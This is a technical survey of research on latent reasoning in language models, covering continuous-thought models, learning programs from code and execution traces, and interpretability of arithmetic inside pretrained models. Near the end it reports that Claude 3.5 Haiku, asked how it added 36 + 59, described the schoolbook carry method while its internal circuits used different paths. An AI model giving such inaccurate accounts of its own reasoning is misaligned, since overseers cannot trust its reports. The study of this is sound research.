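Since solving GSM8K problems requires the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched those vectors for the written steps. They applied the model's output layer to each vector and listed the ten most likely tokens, a method called the logit lens. Suppose a problem says that Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Starting from 70, they checked whether 30 and 40 appeared at earlier positions, and whether the numbers used to compute 30 and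 40 appeared earlier still or in the question.

They found a complete valid solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's. For wrong answers, the rates were only 36% and 24%. When they searched instead for solutions to five other random problems, they found at least one in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI. The rate for correct answers fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI. But there were at most 20 five-step problems for each model, and the method can miss decimals and longer numbers.

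Solutions to other problems mostly contain different numbers, so even a model that computed 10 × 3 and never used the result would beat this control. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results even more often in the placeholder model than in CODI. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the steps much less closely as problems got longer. The placeholder model may well have computed real intermediate results in parallel, but finding readable numbers in a model's vectors is not by itself evidence that the model passes them from one vector to the next.

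Swapping vectors between problems gives better evidence. In a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, the third and fifth vectors hold the two intermediate results of three-step word problems. Replacing them with average vectors from other problems that have the same intermediate results leaves accuracy unchanged, while using averages from problems with different results lowers it. Replacing only the fifth vector sometimes produces the answer that the new value implies, and does so far more often than replacing it with a random vector. CODI can therefore pass on at least one real intermediate result, although the problems came from 20 fixed templates.

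### Where CODI skips steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested longer chains. They trained three-layer CODI models on a calculation in which every step depends on the one before:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the states are 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. This counts as two hops.

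Using the logit lens and trained probes on two-hop problems, Liang and Pan found the middle state (22 in the example) in all six vectors. They then changed the second input and copied in activations from the original run. Copying at the marker before the first vector always restored the right answer. Copying at the first vector restored it in about 80% of cases, and at the second in about 70%. Copying at the third vector or later never restored it, although the middle state was still readable there. The model had apparently computed this state before it fed back any vector. Attention carried the last input to the answer position by a separate, direct route.

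With three hops, both intermediate states were readable. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were, and raising the number of vectors to 20 did not change this in 31-hop chains. The pattern remained when Liang and Pan removed the term that aligns the student with the teacher, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's training on written steps. Training on written steps therefore affected what the model computed, but did not make it compute every step.

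How well this worked depended on the modulus:

| Modulus | Answers alone | CODI | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 6% | 17% | 94% |
| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 26% | 44% | 100% |

Liang and Pan explain this by how much the answer depends on earlier steps. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns ten different states, including 7 and 12, into 20. After such a step, the answer no longer depends on which of the ten came before. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges states, so the answer depends on the whole chain.

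They describe the result as a split between prime and composite moduli, but the effect appears gradual in their data. Although 46 is composite, nearly all the merging steps modulo 46 combine only two states, and CODI did poorly there, as it did with prime moduli. Either way, CODI did well only where much of the chain could be forgotten, so its method is a shortcut.

### Several branches in one vector

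Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA. A written step has to name one category, so a model that picks the wrong branch may get stuck. A vector could instead hold several branches at once, for example as a weighted sum of the vectors for different categories. Researchers call this superposition. If $F_d$ is the set of categories that can be reached in exactly d steps, a model could update the whole set with each new vector:

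$$F_{d+1} = \{v : \text{some } u \in F_d \text{ has a link to } v\}.$$

This is breadth-first search. Six vectors would be enough for a six-step puzzle, no matter how many branches it had. Later theoretical work showed that transformers can use superposition to search graphs more efficiently.

The experimental evidence came from making Coconut return to text after a few vectors and measuring the probability it assigned to each possible next category. Early on, several categories had substantial probability, and later the probability concentrated on those that led to the answer. But Aswal and colleagues got the same pattern from the placeholder model, which has no feedback. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the curriculum's stages, the pattern reversed. Also, most of the probability was on categories that led to the answer, whereas superposition requires wrong branches to be present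 too.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that in a fine-tuned Coconut model, the final answer was already the most likely category before the first vector. The model seems to have solved the puzzle while reading it and then repeated the answer. It got 99.0% right with the vectors and 96.6% without them.

The same researchers also found the best case for superposition so far. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and in those with two or four layers the correct next category had the most probability but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. These networks also needed their vectors:

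| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vectors | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without vectors | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Deeper networks apparently had enough layers to use a shortcut within one pass. Even in the shallow ones, a spread of probability might only reflect uncertainty about the next step, and it doesn't show that later vectors build on the wrong branches too. These networks were also trained to give the first category after one vector, the second after two, and so on, which rewarded them for proceeding in steps.

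Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining discourages superposition because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers. They tested QwQ-32B, a pretrained reasoning model, with inputs that mixed the vectors of several likely tokens. The model processed each mixture almost exactly as it processed the most likely token alone, but one token usually dominated the mixture to begin with.

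### A search procedure learned without traces

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, claim to have found a real search procedure. They trained four-layer networks from scratch on 400,000 ProsQA-style puzzles with three to six steps. One network answered directly, one wrote out the shortest chain, one used placeholder tokens, and two fed vectors back in as input. The two that used vectors were trained without written steps. In one of them, the part that produced the answer had access to the vectors but not the puzzle, so the vectors had to contain all the information it needed.

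To test this network, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of eight-step puzzles that differed only in where two links led, which reversed the correct answer. They copied one vector from the first puzzle's run into the second's. Copying an early vector was enough to switch the answer when the difference was near the start of the chain, but only later vectors worked when it was further along. A search spreading outwards from the start would produce this pattern. The pattern was weaker in the network whose answer could draw on the puzzle directly, and absent with placeholders.

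Eight of the network's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks were enough to reproduce its choice between the two answers in about 91% of new puzzles with seven to twelve steps. Without those eight, agreement fell to 53%, about the level of guessing. One attention head finds links that start from categories already reached and retrieves the categories they lead to. A feed-forward block then helps add those categories to the next vector.

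This evidence meets most of the demands that Aswal and colleagues make, since it includes controls without feedback and interventions with a predicted outcome. The two papers are compatible, because Aswal and colleagues studied pretrained models that had learned from written steps. Together with Liang and Pan's work, these studies cover three of the four kinds of test for a learned program:

| Study | Longer problems than in training | Values read from activations | Causal intervention |
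|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | No | Steps of the solution | Removing vectors |
| Liang and Pan | No | Intermediate states | Copying activations |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | No | Likely next categories | Removing vectors |
| Aswal and colleagues | No | Steps and next categories | Removing, copying and amplifying |
| Cheng and Zhang | Yes | Similarity to the search frontier | Swapping vectors, removing components |

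None of them tests new combinations, because each model had learned only one task.

On puzzles with seven to twelve steps, the two networks with vectors were the most accurate, and the network that had learned to write out the chain was the least accurate. This network had learned a shortcut from the training puzzles, where the right first step tended to lead to a category with few incoming and many outgoing links. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this pattern, the network often took the wrong first step.

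The comparison is somewhat unfair to written steps. The network that wrote its steps had to produce longer chains than any it was trained on, while the others always used the same number of vectors. Cheng and Zhang also generated the longer puzzles by a different method, so the cues changed along with the length. And the wrong candidate in these puzzles was never connected to the starting point, so a network only had to find which candidate was connected. Still, training on correct written steps did not stop the first network from choosing its first step by a superficial cue, while two networks trained only on puzzles and answers relied on such cues much less.

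## Training on source code, execution traces and search traces

The training data discussed so far consist of problems with answers and, in many cases, steps for particular inputs. Source code instead describes a procedure for every input without showing it run on any. Large models train on a lot of code. If they can turn function definitions into latent programs, they may learn many procedures without training on examples of their execution.

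### Running a program known only from its source code

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether models can do this. They fine-tuned pretrained models on two groups of programs. For the first group, the training data contained the source code and examples of inputs with their outputs. For the second group, they contained only the source code. The models then had to run the second group's programs on given inputs. ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the method that calculates how training should adjust each weight.)

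One of the programs is:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

For x = −7, t0 is −14 and the result is 14. If this program is in the second group, a model that answers 14 can't have memorised the answer, because nothing in its training paired the name "Blaankle" with an input.

Cook and colleagues compared two training orders:

1. The model first trains on the first group's code and examples, with supervised fine-tuning. It then trains on the second group's code alone. By the time it reads the new programs, it has already practised connecting code with outputs.
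2. The model first trains on the code of both groups. It then practises running the first group's programs, with reinforcement learning. To run the second group's programs, it has to apply this practice to code it read earlier.

They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Programs | Problems per program |
|---|---|---|
| Random arithmetic | 1,000 generated Python functions that turn one whole number into another; the main experiment used 100 per group | 100, with 10 kept for testing |
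| Leetcode | 702 solutions to common programming puzzles; 500 with examples and 100 without | 20, with 10 kept for testing |
| Ciphers | 3 invented ciphers | 400, with 300 kept for testing |

On random arithmetic, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters could run some of the programs they had been trained on only as source code. Larger models did better, and writing out the steps helped at every size. Without written steps, the smallest model almost always failed. Accuracy fell as programs got longer, but writing out the steps slowed this decline for the two larger models.

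The results without written steps are better evidence for latent programs, since the model has to retrieve the definition and run several lines of it in one forward pass. A model that writes steps might recall the text of the code and then execute it as if it were in the prompt. Its weights would then hold the program as text, along with a general skill at running code. But nobody has examined the internals of these models, and some correct answers may come from heuristics, for example that Blaankle's output is always even and never negative.

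Cook and colleagues made the task harder by defining new functions that apply one learned program to the output of another. The Llama models could sometimes run these functions, but only when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o occasionally succeeded without writing steps, although Cook and colleagues caution that OpenAI's interface may have used extra computation they couldn't see.

They also replaced the code with equivalent descriptions, such as "A Blaankle is a process that takes an input value, doubles it...". The 8-billion-parameter model learned far less from these than from code. Code might be easier to internalise because its structure is regular, but the model may also just have had more practice with code, having seen a lot of it in pretraining. The method also depended on repeating each program with variation. Each program appeared 30 times, with a different request and introductory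 sentence around the same code.

The paper's subtitle originally referred to "reusable algorithmic abstractions" but was later changed to *An instruction is worth 100 examples when finetuning LLMs*. The later version adds experiments in which models learn a formal grammar from its rules and then must generate text that follows it, so the effect is not limited to code. It also reports that learning from prose improves with model size.

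### Why the training order matters

Supervised fine-tuning worked well in the first order but mostly failed in the second. When the second stage used reinforcement learning instead, even the 1-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning on a fixed set of good and bad answers fell in between. Cook and colleagues conclude that models benefit both from seeing wrong answers and from training on their own current outputs. But they ran each experiment with only one random seed and tested the second order only with written steps. Reinforcement learning could therefore have helped the models recall code and use it in their written steps without improving what they can do in a single forward pass.

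On Leetcode, the first stage alone improved accuracy on the programs without examples. The models had probably seen those programs in pretraining. This suggests that a model can retain code it can't yet run well, and that practice on other programs helps the model use that code.

The ciphers are the best test of transfer, because the models could not have encountered them before. In a Caesar cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. The invented cipher "Alice" adds each letter's position in the text to the shift. With a shift of 3 and positions counted from zero, C moves three places, A four and T five, so "CAT" becomes "FEY". A Caesar cipher with the same shift would give "FDW".

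Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Leetcode programs with examples, and then on only the source code of invented ciphers. Before this training, the model could not encrypt text with these ciphers, but afterwards it did so with reasonable accuracy. They trained another copy on worked encryptions whose shifts clustered around 13, the most common shift in real text. This copy's best accuracy was higher, but it did much worse on rare shifts, whereas the accuracy of the model trained on code varied less between shifts.

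We would expect that evenness if the model had learned a procedure. But both models did better on very small and very large shifts, which leave letters close to where they started (a shift of 25 is one step backwards). An exact program would work equally well for every shift. The ciphers are also variations on well-known ones, and Cook and colleagues present their method as a way to teach a model new combinations of operations it already understands, rather than new reasoning abilities.

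### A small model that runs random programs

An execution trace records the states a program passes through on a particular input, which the source code does not show. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer with 59.5 million parameters on such traces to run programs in MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. MicroPy can in principle express any computation, but it has no built-in arithmetic, so a program has to add numbers bit by bit.

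At each step, the model receives the function definitions, the current values of the variables and the expression it is working on. It then writes the next small step, which is either a retrieval (looking up a definition or value) or a rewrite (simplifying an expression). For example, it rewrites IF(e₁, e₂, e₃) as e₂ if e₁ is true, and as e₃ otherwise.

Suppose foo and bar are functions that return their input unchanged, and the model has to evaluate foo(bar(obj1)). It starts with the inner call, retrieves the body of bar, looks up the value of its variable x and gets obj1. It then does the same for foo.

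A complete record of a long run would soon become too long for the model to read. Xu and colleagues therefore used PENCIL, a method that deletes finished work. If the text consists of earlier material α, the working β for a smaller calculation and its result γ, ordinary software shortens it:

$$\alpha\,\beta\,\gamma \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha\,\gamma.$$

The length of the text then depends on how much the program has to store at once rather than on how long it runs.

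The training programs were random and mostly meaningless, and their traces had at most 128 lines. Xu and colleagues tested the model on 252 programs written by people. These copied or flipped strings of bits, added or multiplied binary numbers, and checked or solved small logic puzzles with up to four true-or-false variables. The model got every token right in all 224,708 steps. The longest run was a multiplication with 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit.

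This is impressive, but the text at any step had at most 2,197 tokens, which is within the 4,096-token maximum used in training. The test programs are also less varied than one would expect from their number. For instance, the nine addition programs seem to apply the same procedure to numbers of two to ten bits.

Two failures help to show what the model learned. Both occurred in versions that Xu and colleagues had trained on narrower data:

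- **A long list.** One step required the model to merge two lists of changes into a list with 52 entries, longer than any it had written in training. It put a wrong object name in the 18th entry, then continued correctly.
- **A function without inputs.** Every function in the training data had at least one input. On a program that used a function with none, the model made seven errors in 3,544 steps, all of them where the program called that function. This was enough to make the run fail.

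The errors disappeared when the training data included such cases. Yet the rule for calling a function is the same whether it has two inputs or none, so a hand-written interpreter would not need separate examples of each. The model apparently learned to make each kind of step that appeared in its training. Since MicroPy has a limited number of step types, this can be enough to run programs it was not trained on.

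### Longer programs and longer traces

Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, got less reliable results with larger models. Sun trained transformers with about 154 million parameters to write execution traces for random Python programs. Each step was trivial, since the only arithmetic was adding or subtracting 1 and the only comparisons were "equal" and "not equal". The programs had no nested loops. Those used for training had up to 40 lines, ten variables and lists of up to ten numbers, and their traces had up to 103 steps.

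The models differed mainly in how they represented positions. RoPE, a standard method, rotates vectors according to their position. ALiBi gives distant tokens less attention, and NaPE does this in only half of the attention heads. The table shows the share of traces that were correct in every step:

| Test | RoPE | No position code | ALiBi | NaPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 103 steps, as in training | 92.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
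| 10 to 15 numbers in a list | 65.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| 10 to 50 variables | 92.9% | 94.1% | 92.1% | 98.4% |
| 121 to 142 steps | 78.5% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| 172 to 300 steps | 3.9% | 14.2% | 39.5% | 93.5% |
| Programs with 41 to 60 lines | 40.8% | 46.5% | 50.8% | 57.4% |

A model has more chances to make a mistake on a longer trace, so some decline would be normal even if it had learned the right procedure. If the RoPE model made errors at the same rate per step as on traces of about 97 steps, it would get about 83% of 236-step traces right. It got only 3.9% of the longest traces right, so its steps must have become less reliable. For the NaPE model, the same calculation predicts 96%, close to the actual 93.5%, so it seems to have learned a step that works about as well later in a trace as earlier.

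The best design got 64.8% of the longer programs right. It was a model without position codes, plus a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens. Adding that component reduced accuracy on longer lists from 90.3% to 58.0%. A model can therefore generalise to one kind of larger problem while getting worse at another, so saying that a model that runs programs "generalises" is vague unless the kind of problem is specified.

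Xu and colleagues also used RoPE, so position codes alone can't explain why their model did so much better. Deleting finished work probably helped, because the model never had to locate the current step in a very long trace. Their model also trained on roughly 50 times as much text as each of Sun's models.

### Traces of real Python code

MicroPy has only a few basic operations, whereas Python has a large library of functions, each with detailed rules. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined CWM, a language model that Copet and colleagues had trained on execution traces of Python programs. After each executed line, CWM writes down any changes to the program's variables. If a function with input x = 3 contains the line "y = x + 1", CWM writes that line and then records y = 4.

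CWM correctly predicted the output for 85.0% of 800 test cases from the benchmark CruxEval-O and 91.4% of 723 from HumanEval. It failed on some cases because the trace became too long to finish. On CruxEval-O, strings of characters made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions.

Rahmani attributes this to tokenisation. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but the tokeniser divides "a-.-.b" in a way that never produces that token. A model that has to split the text at each "-." may then fail to find the separator.

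To test the explanation, Rahmani had CWM apply several functions in a row. It got all 70 chains of five functions right when the functions worked on data other than strings, such as numbers and lists. It got individual string functions right about 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 75% for chains of two and 25% for chains of five. If errors were independent, its accuracy on those chains would be about 91% and 79%.

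The tokeniser is a plausible cause, but the comparison does not completely isolate it, because a string, unlike a true-or-false value, can get longer and more irregular with every function. Rewriting the failed programs to show more intermediate values in the trace raised accuracy on strings by only three to five percentage points.

Another test required CWM to track five variables that exchanged values up to 128 times. CWM writes down the result of each exchange, so each forward pass should require little computation, but its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 exchanges. Most of these failures began when it wrote the wrong next command, even though the program was in its prompt. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 exchanges.

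CWM can therefore carry out this kind of command reliably, but it loses its place in the program. A computer stores the location of the next instruction in a program counter. CWM has to use attention to find the next line in a growing text full of very similar lines.

Of the three systems, Xu and colleagues' model is the closest to an interpreter, because it ran unfamiliar programs without error. But its latent program covers only one small step, and the rest of the computation is in the text and the surrounding software. For full Python, the evidence better fits broad skill at familiar operations, with weak spots that a real interpreter would not have. Tests that change the rules of the programming language can further distinguish such skill from a learned interpreter.

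### Program states in a model that never saw them

A model might also keep track of a program's state internally, without writing it down. To look for this, Jin and Rinard (*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, 2023) trained a language model to predict the text of programs that move a robot around a grid. Each came with examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the training data did not include the states in between.

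Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden activations while it wrote a new program. They also ran the unfinished program on its five example inputs to find the robot's state at each point. They then trained a small probe to predict these states from the activations, and repeated this every 4,000 steps of the model's training, or about 5% of the total. The probe became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs.

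The objection to a probe for the carry in addition also applies here. The probe may do the computation itself, in this case by executing the commands written so far.

As a control, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands but kept the same programs and activations. For example, "turn left" could mean "turn right" and vice versa. They computed the states that would follow under the new rules and trained another probe to predict them. If the original probe had only read the commands from the activations and executed them itself, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily. The new probe did worse, which suggests that the model's activations already encoded some of the program's execution under the original rules.

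This control answers the objection well, and similar controls would strengthen many other probing studies. But it doesn't show that the model uses the states to generate its next command. Showing that would require a causal intervention.

### Does a search trace teach search?

Many problems require trying several possibilities and abandoning those that fail, whereas each step in the traces above follows from the last. In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on records of such searches and called the method Stream of Search. Cook and colleagues cite it as evidence that a language model can learn to imitate search by predicting the next token.

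The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 10, each must be used once, and the target is 43. A search might try 10 × 5 = 50 and 50 − 7 = 43, but this leaves 2 unused, so it would go back. It might then find 5 × 7 = 35, 35 + 10 = 45 and 45 − 2 = 43.

Simple search programs generated the training traces, which included the programs' mistakes and dead ends. A model trained on these traces solved more new problems than one trained only on the correct paths. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the first model also solved some problems that none of the search programs could solve. Copying the programs would not easily explain this, so the model seems to have learned something useful about search from the traces.

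Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues cast doubt on this kind of conclusion in 2025. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of places it could explore next and always chooses the one with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h,$$

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. Because A* follows exact rules, software can check every step of a trace as well as the final path.

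Models trained on correct traces found more paths than models trained on answers alone, but some of their correct paths followed invalid traces. Stechly and colleagues then replaced each training maze's trace with one from a different maze but kept the correct final path. Models trained on these mismatched traces solved about as many mazes as those trained on the right traces. In some cases they solved more, including mazes of a kind not in the training data.

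The models trained on mismatched traces can't have found their paths by following the written search, so they must have worked them out in their hidden activations. The trace could still have helped by giving them more forward passes before the answer, much as placeholder tokens did in Aswal and colleagues' experiments. The mismatched traces also contained valid searches of other mazes, from which a model might learn something about mazes in general.

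To show that a model learned the procedure in its training traces, researchers need more than a higher score after training. They also have to check whether the traces the model writes follow that procedure and whether changing a step in them changes the answer.

Despite this result, the content of traces can matter in other tasks. In the hidden-parity problem, the intermediate values help because they show which bits belong together, and values from another problem would not. In MicroPy, each step works directly on the text that the previous step produced, so a wrong step usually leads to a wrong result. Mazes seem different because a model can find many paths without using the written search. How much a model learns from a trace probably depends on whether it has another way to get the answer.

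### A faster method than the teacher's

Training on correct traces may also lead a model to a different procedure from the one they show. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, prove this for a simplified transformer with one layer. It receives examples of inputs and outputs and has to find the weights w* that connect them, as in

$$y = w^*_1x_1 + w^*_2x_2 + \dots + w^*_dx_d.$$

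The written steps are successive estimates of these weights, in the form of vectors.

Training has two stages:

1. The network learns to imitate gradient descent, which improves each estimate by moving it a small distance in the direction that most reduces the error.
2. The network produces its own series of estimates, and training moves every one of them closer to the true weights. Nobody shows it a better method.

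After the second stage, the network's steps closely match the heavy-ball method:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t g_t + \beta_t (w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at the current estimate, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The last term adds part of the previous movement, so the estimate keeps moving like a heavy rolling ball. Without it, the formula is ordinary gradient descent.

If a single weight's true value is 1, and gradient descent starts at 0 and removes a quarter of the remaining error at each step, its first three estimates are 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58. If the heavy-ball method also repeats a quarter of its previous movement, its estimates are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.69. With many weights, one step size has to suit all of them, and repeating part of the previous movement helps most with the weights that would otherwise improve slowly.

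Cai and Cao prove that, in the second half of the series, the network's estimates approach those of the heavy-ball method with the best possible coefficients, though one step behind. The proof assumes large problems, special starting weights and at least ten examples per unknown weight. Their experiments drop several of these assumptions. With 16 unknown weights, 32 examples and 24 steps, a network that started from random weights still matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. A network with only the first stage of training performed like gradient descent, as did one with both stages but no position codes.

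The network did "discover" the faster method in the sense that no training example showed it, but the network's design left few alternatives. At each step, it has access to all its earlier estimates and can learn how much weight to give each one. Gradient descent and the heavy-ball method both work this way, so the second stage mainly had to find better coefficients. The network also learns coefficients for numbered steps up to a fixed maximum, and Cai and Cao don't show that it could continue beyond that.

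In practice, the network still had to learn the slower method from the teacher's traces before it could learn the faster one. When Cai and Cao trained networks directly on the true weights from a random start, the gradients consistently became too large to compute, and lower learning rates only delayed the failure.

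## Arithmetic and other procedures inside large pretrained models

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly adds 98% of all pairs of numbers below 100 without writing any steps. Its training text included addition in many formats among other material, so the data alone can't show how the model adds. Researchers who looked inside this model and similar ones have described the method in three ways: as a collection of heuristics, as the rotation of numbers around circles, and as a rough calculation that runs alongside an exact one.

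Llama 3.1 has a single token for every whole number up to 999. "57 + 68 =" is therefore four tokens, and the answer, 125, is one token. The model never receives the digits of 57 separately, so it would have to split the numbers into digits before it could add column by column.

### Neurons that respond to patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first looked for the components that matter for arithmetic by replacing one component's activations on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" with those from an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position. From about the middle of the network onwards, the feed-forward networks at that position raise the score of the right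 answer.

To check that these components were enough, they replaced the activations of all the others with averages over many arithmetic problems. The right answer's score was then 0.96, on a scale where 0 is its score with every component averaged and 1 is its score in the untouched model. Researchers call this measure faithfulness.

Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward network computes a number from its input vector and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that number, to the result. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responds to different pairs of numbers, and many plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the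 first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when both numbers are equal. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one such pattern.

When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the type, and by less on other problems. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular problem did more damage. In Pythia, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less. Each neuron apparently contributes a little to the right answer, and the contributions add up. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor run a robust algorithm.

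Pythia's developers also published versions of the model from earlier in its training. Across these versions, the heuristics built up gradually, and they were already the main mechanism in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. Nothing suggested that the model switched late in training from memorised answers to a general procedure, the way Nanda and colleagues' small network did.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but "heuristic" only describes when a neuron responds. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs enough information to determine roughly what the result is. If the vector it receives contains the sizes of both numbers, the neuron could subtract one from the other, which is a small piece of arithmetic. So how much calculation a heuristic neuron does depends on how the model represents numbers.

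### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's vector for a number a is approximately a linear combination of nine values:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

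The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps. A point that moves forward while it circles traces a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix approximation for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's actual vector for the original number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

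Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition in small networks. This method needs no explicit carry. In 57 + 68, for example, 57 is at 0.7 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 68 is at 0.8. These add up to 1.5 turns, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 1.25 turns, the position of both 25 and 125, and the value that grows steadily with the number shows that the answer is above 100.

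In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the test problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated the inputs to these neurons from the helices instead of taking them from the model, about 75% of the performance remained.

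They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so the trigonometry in the paper's title is partly inferred from that step's inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which probably uses a modified or additional method. This matters because Llama is much better at addition than GPT-J and Pythia, which got 80.5% and 77.2% of the sums right.

Models that represent numbers along a line probably also use circles for precision, since small errors matter less on a circle with ten positions than on a line with a hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). But adding along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums with results below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of them right.

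### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic used a different method to study a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in detail. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a range of numbers. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the output, then tested the graph by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

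*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path approximates the sum. In it, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. In it, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

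When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. But the graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence for a latent program. The same model might well follow the schoolbook method, though, if it wrote out the steps before answering.

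The best intervention involves text with no visible sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

The model does use these two paths for addition, but there may be others, since Lindsey and colleagues don't report what percentage of its addition the two explain. Their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The substitute model also reuses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

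### Do the three accounts conflict?

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 will respond to every sum with a particular last digit, so a plot of its responses will look like a remainder heuristic. A neuron that takes its input from the steadily growing value will look like a range heuristic. Lindsey and colleagues' last-digit path corresponds to the first kind of neuron, and their rough path corresponds to the second.

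Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this reading in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons (0.2% of that layer's feed-forward network) that fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum on circles of one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, uses the example 6 + 8. The module computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 at the same time, getting 0, 4 and 4, and together these results point to 14. As with the small networks for modular addition, one can describe this as a set of heuristics or as a single method.

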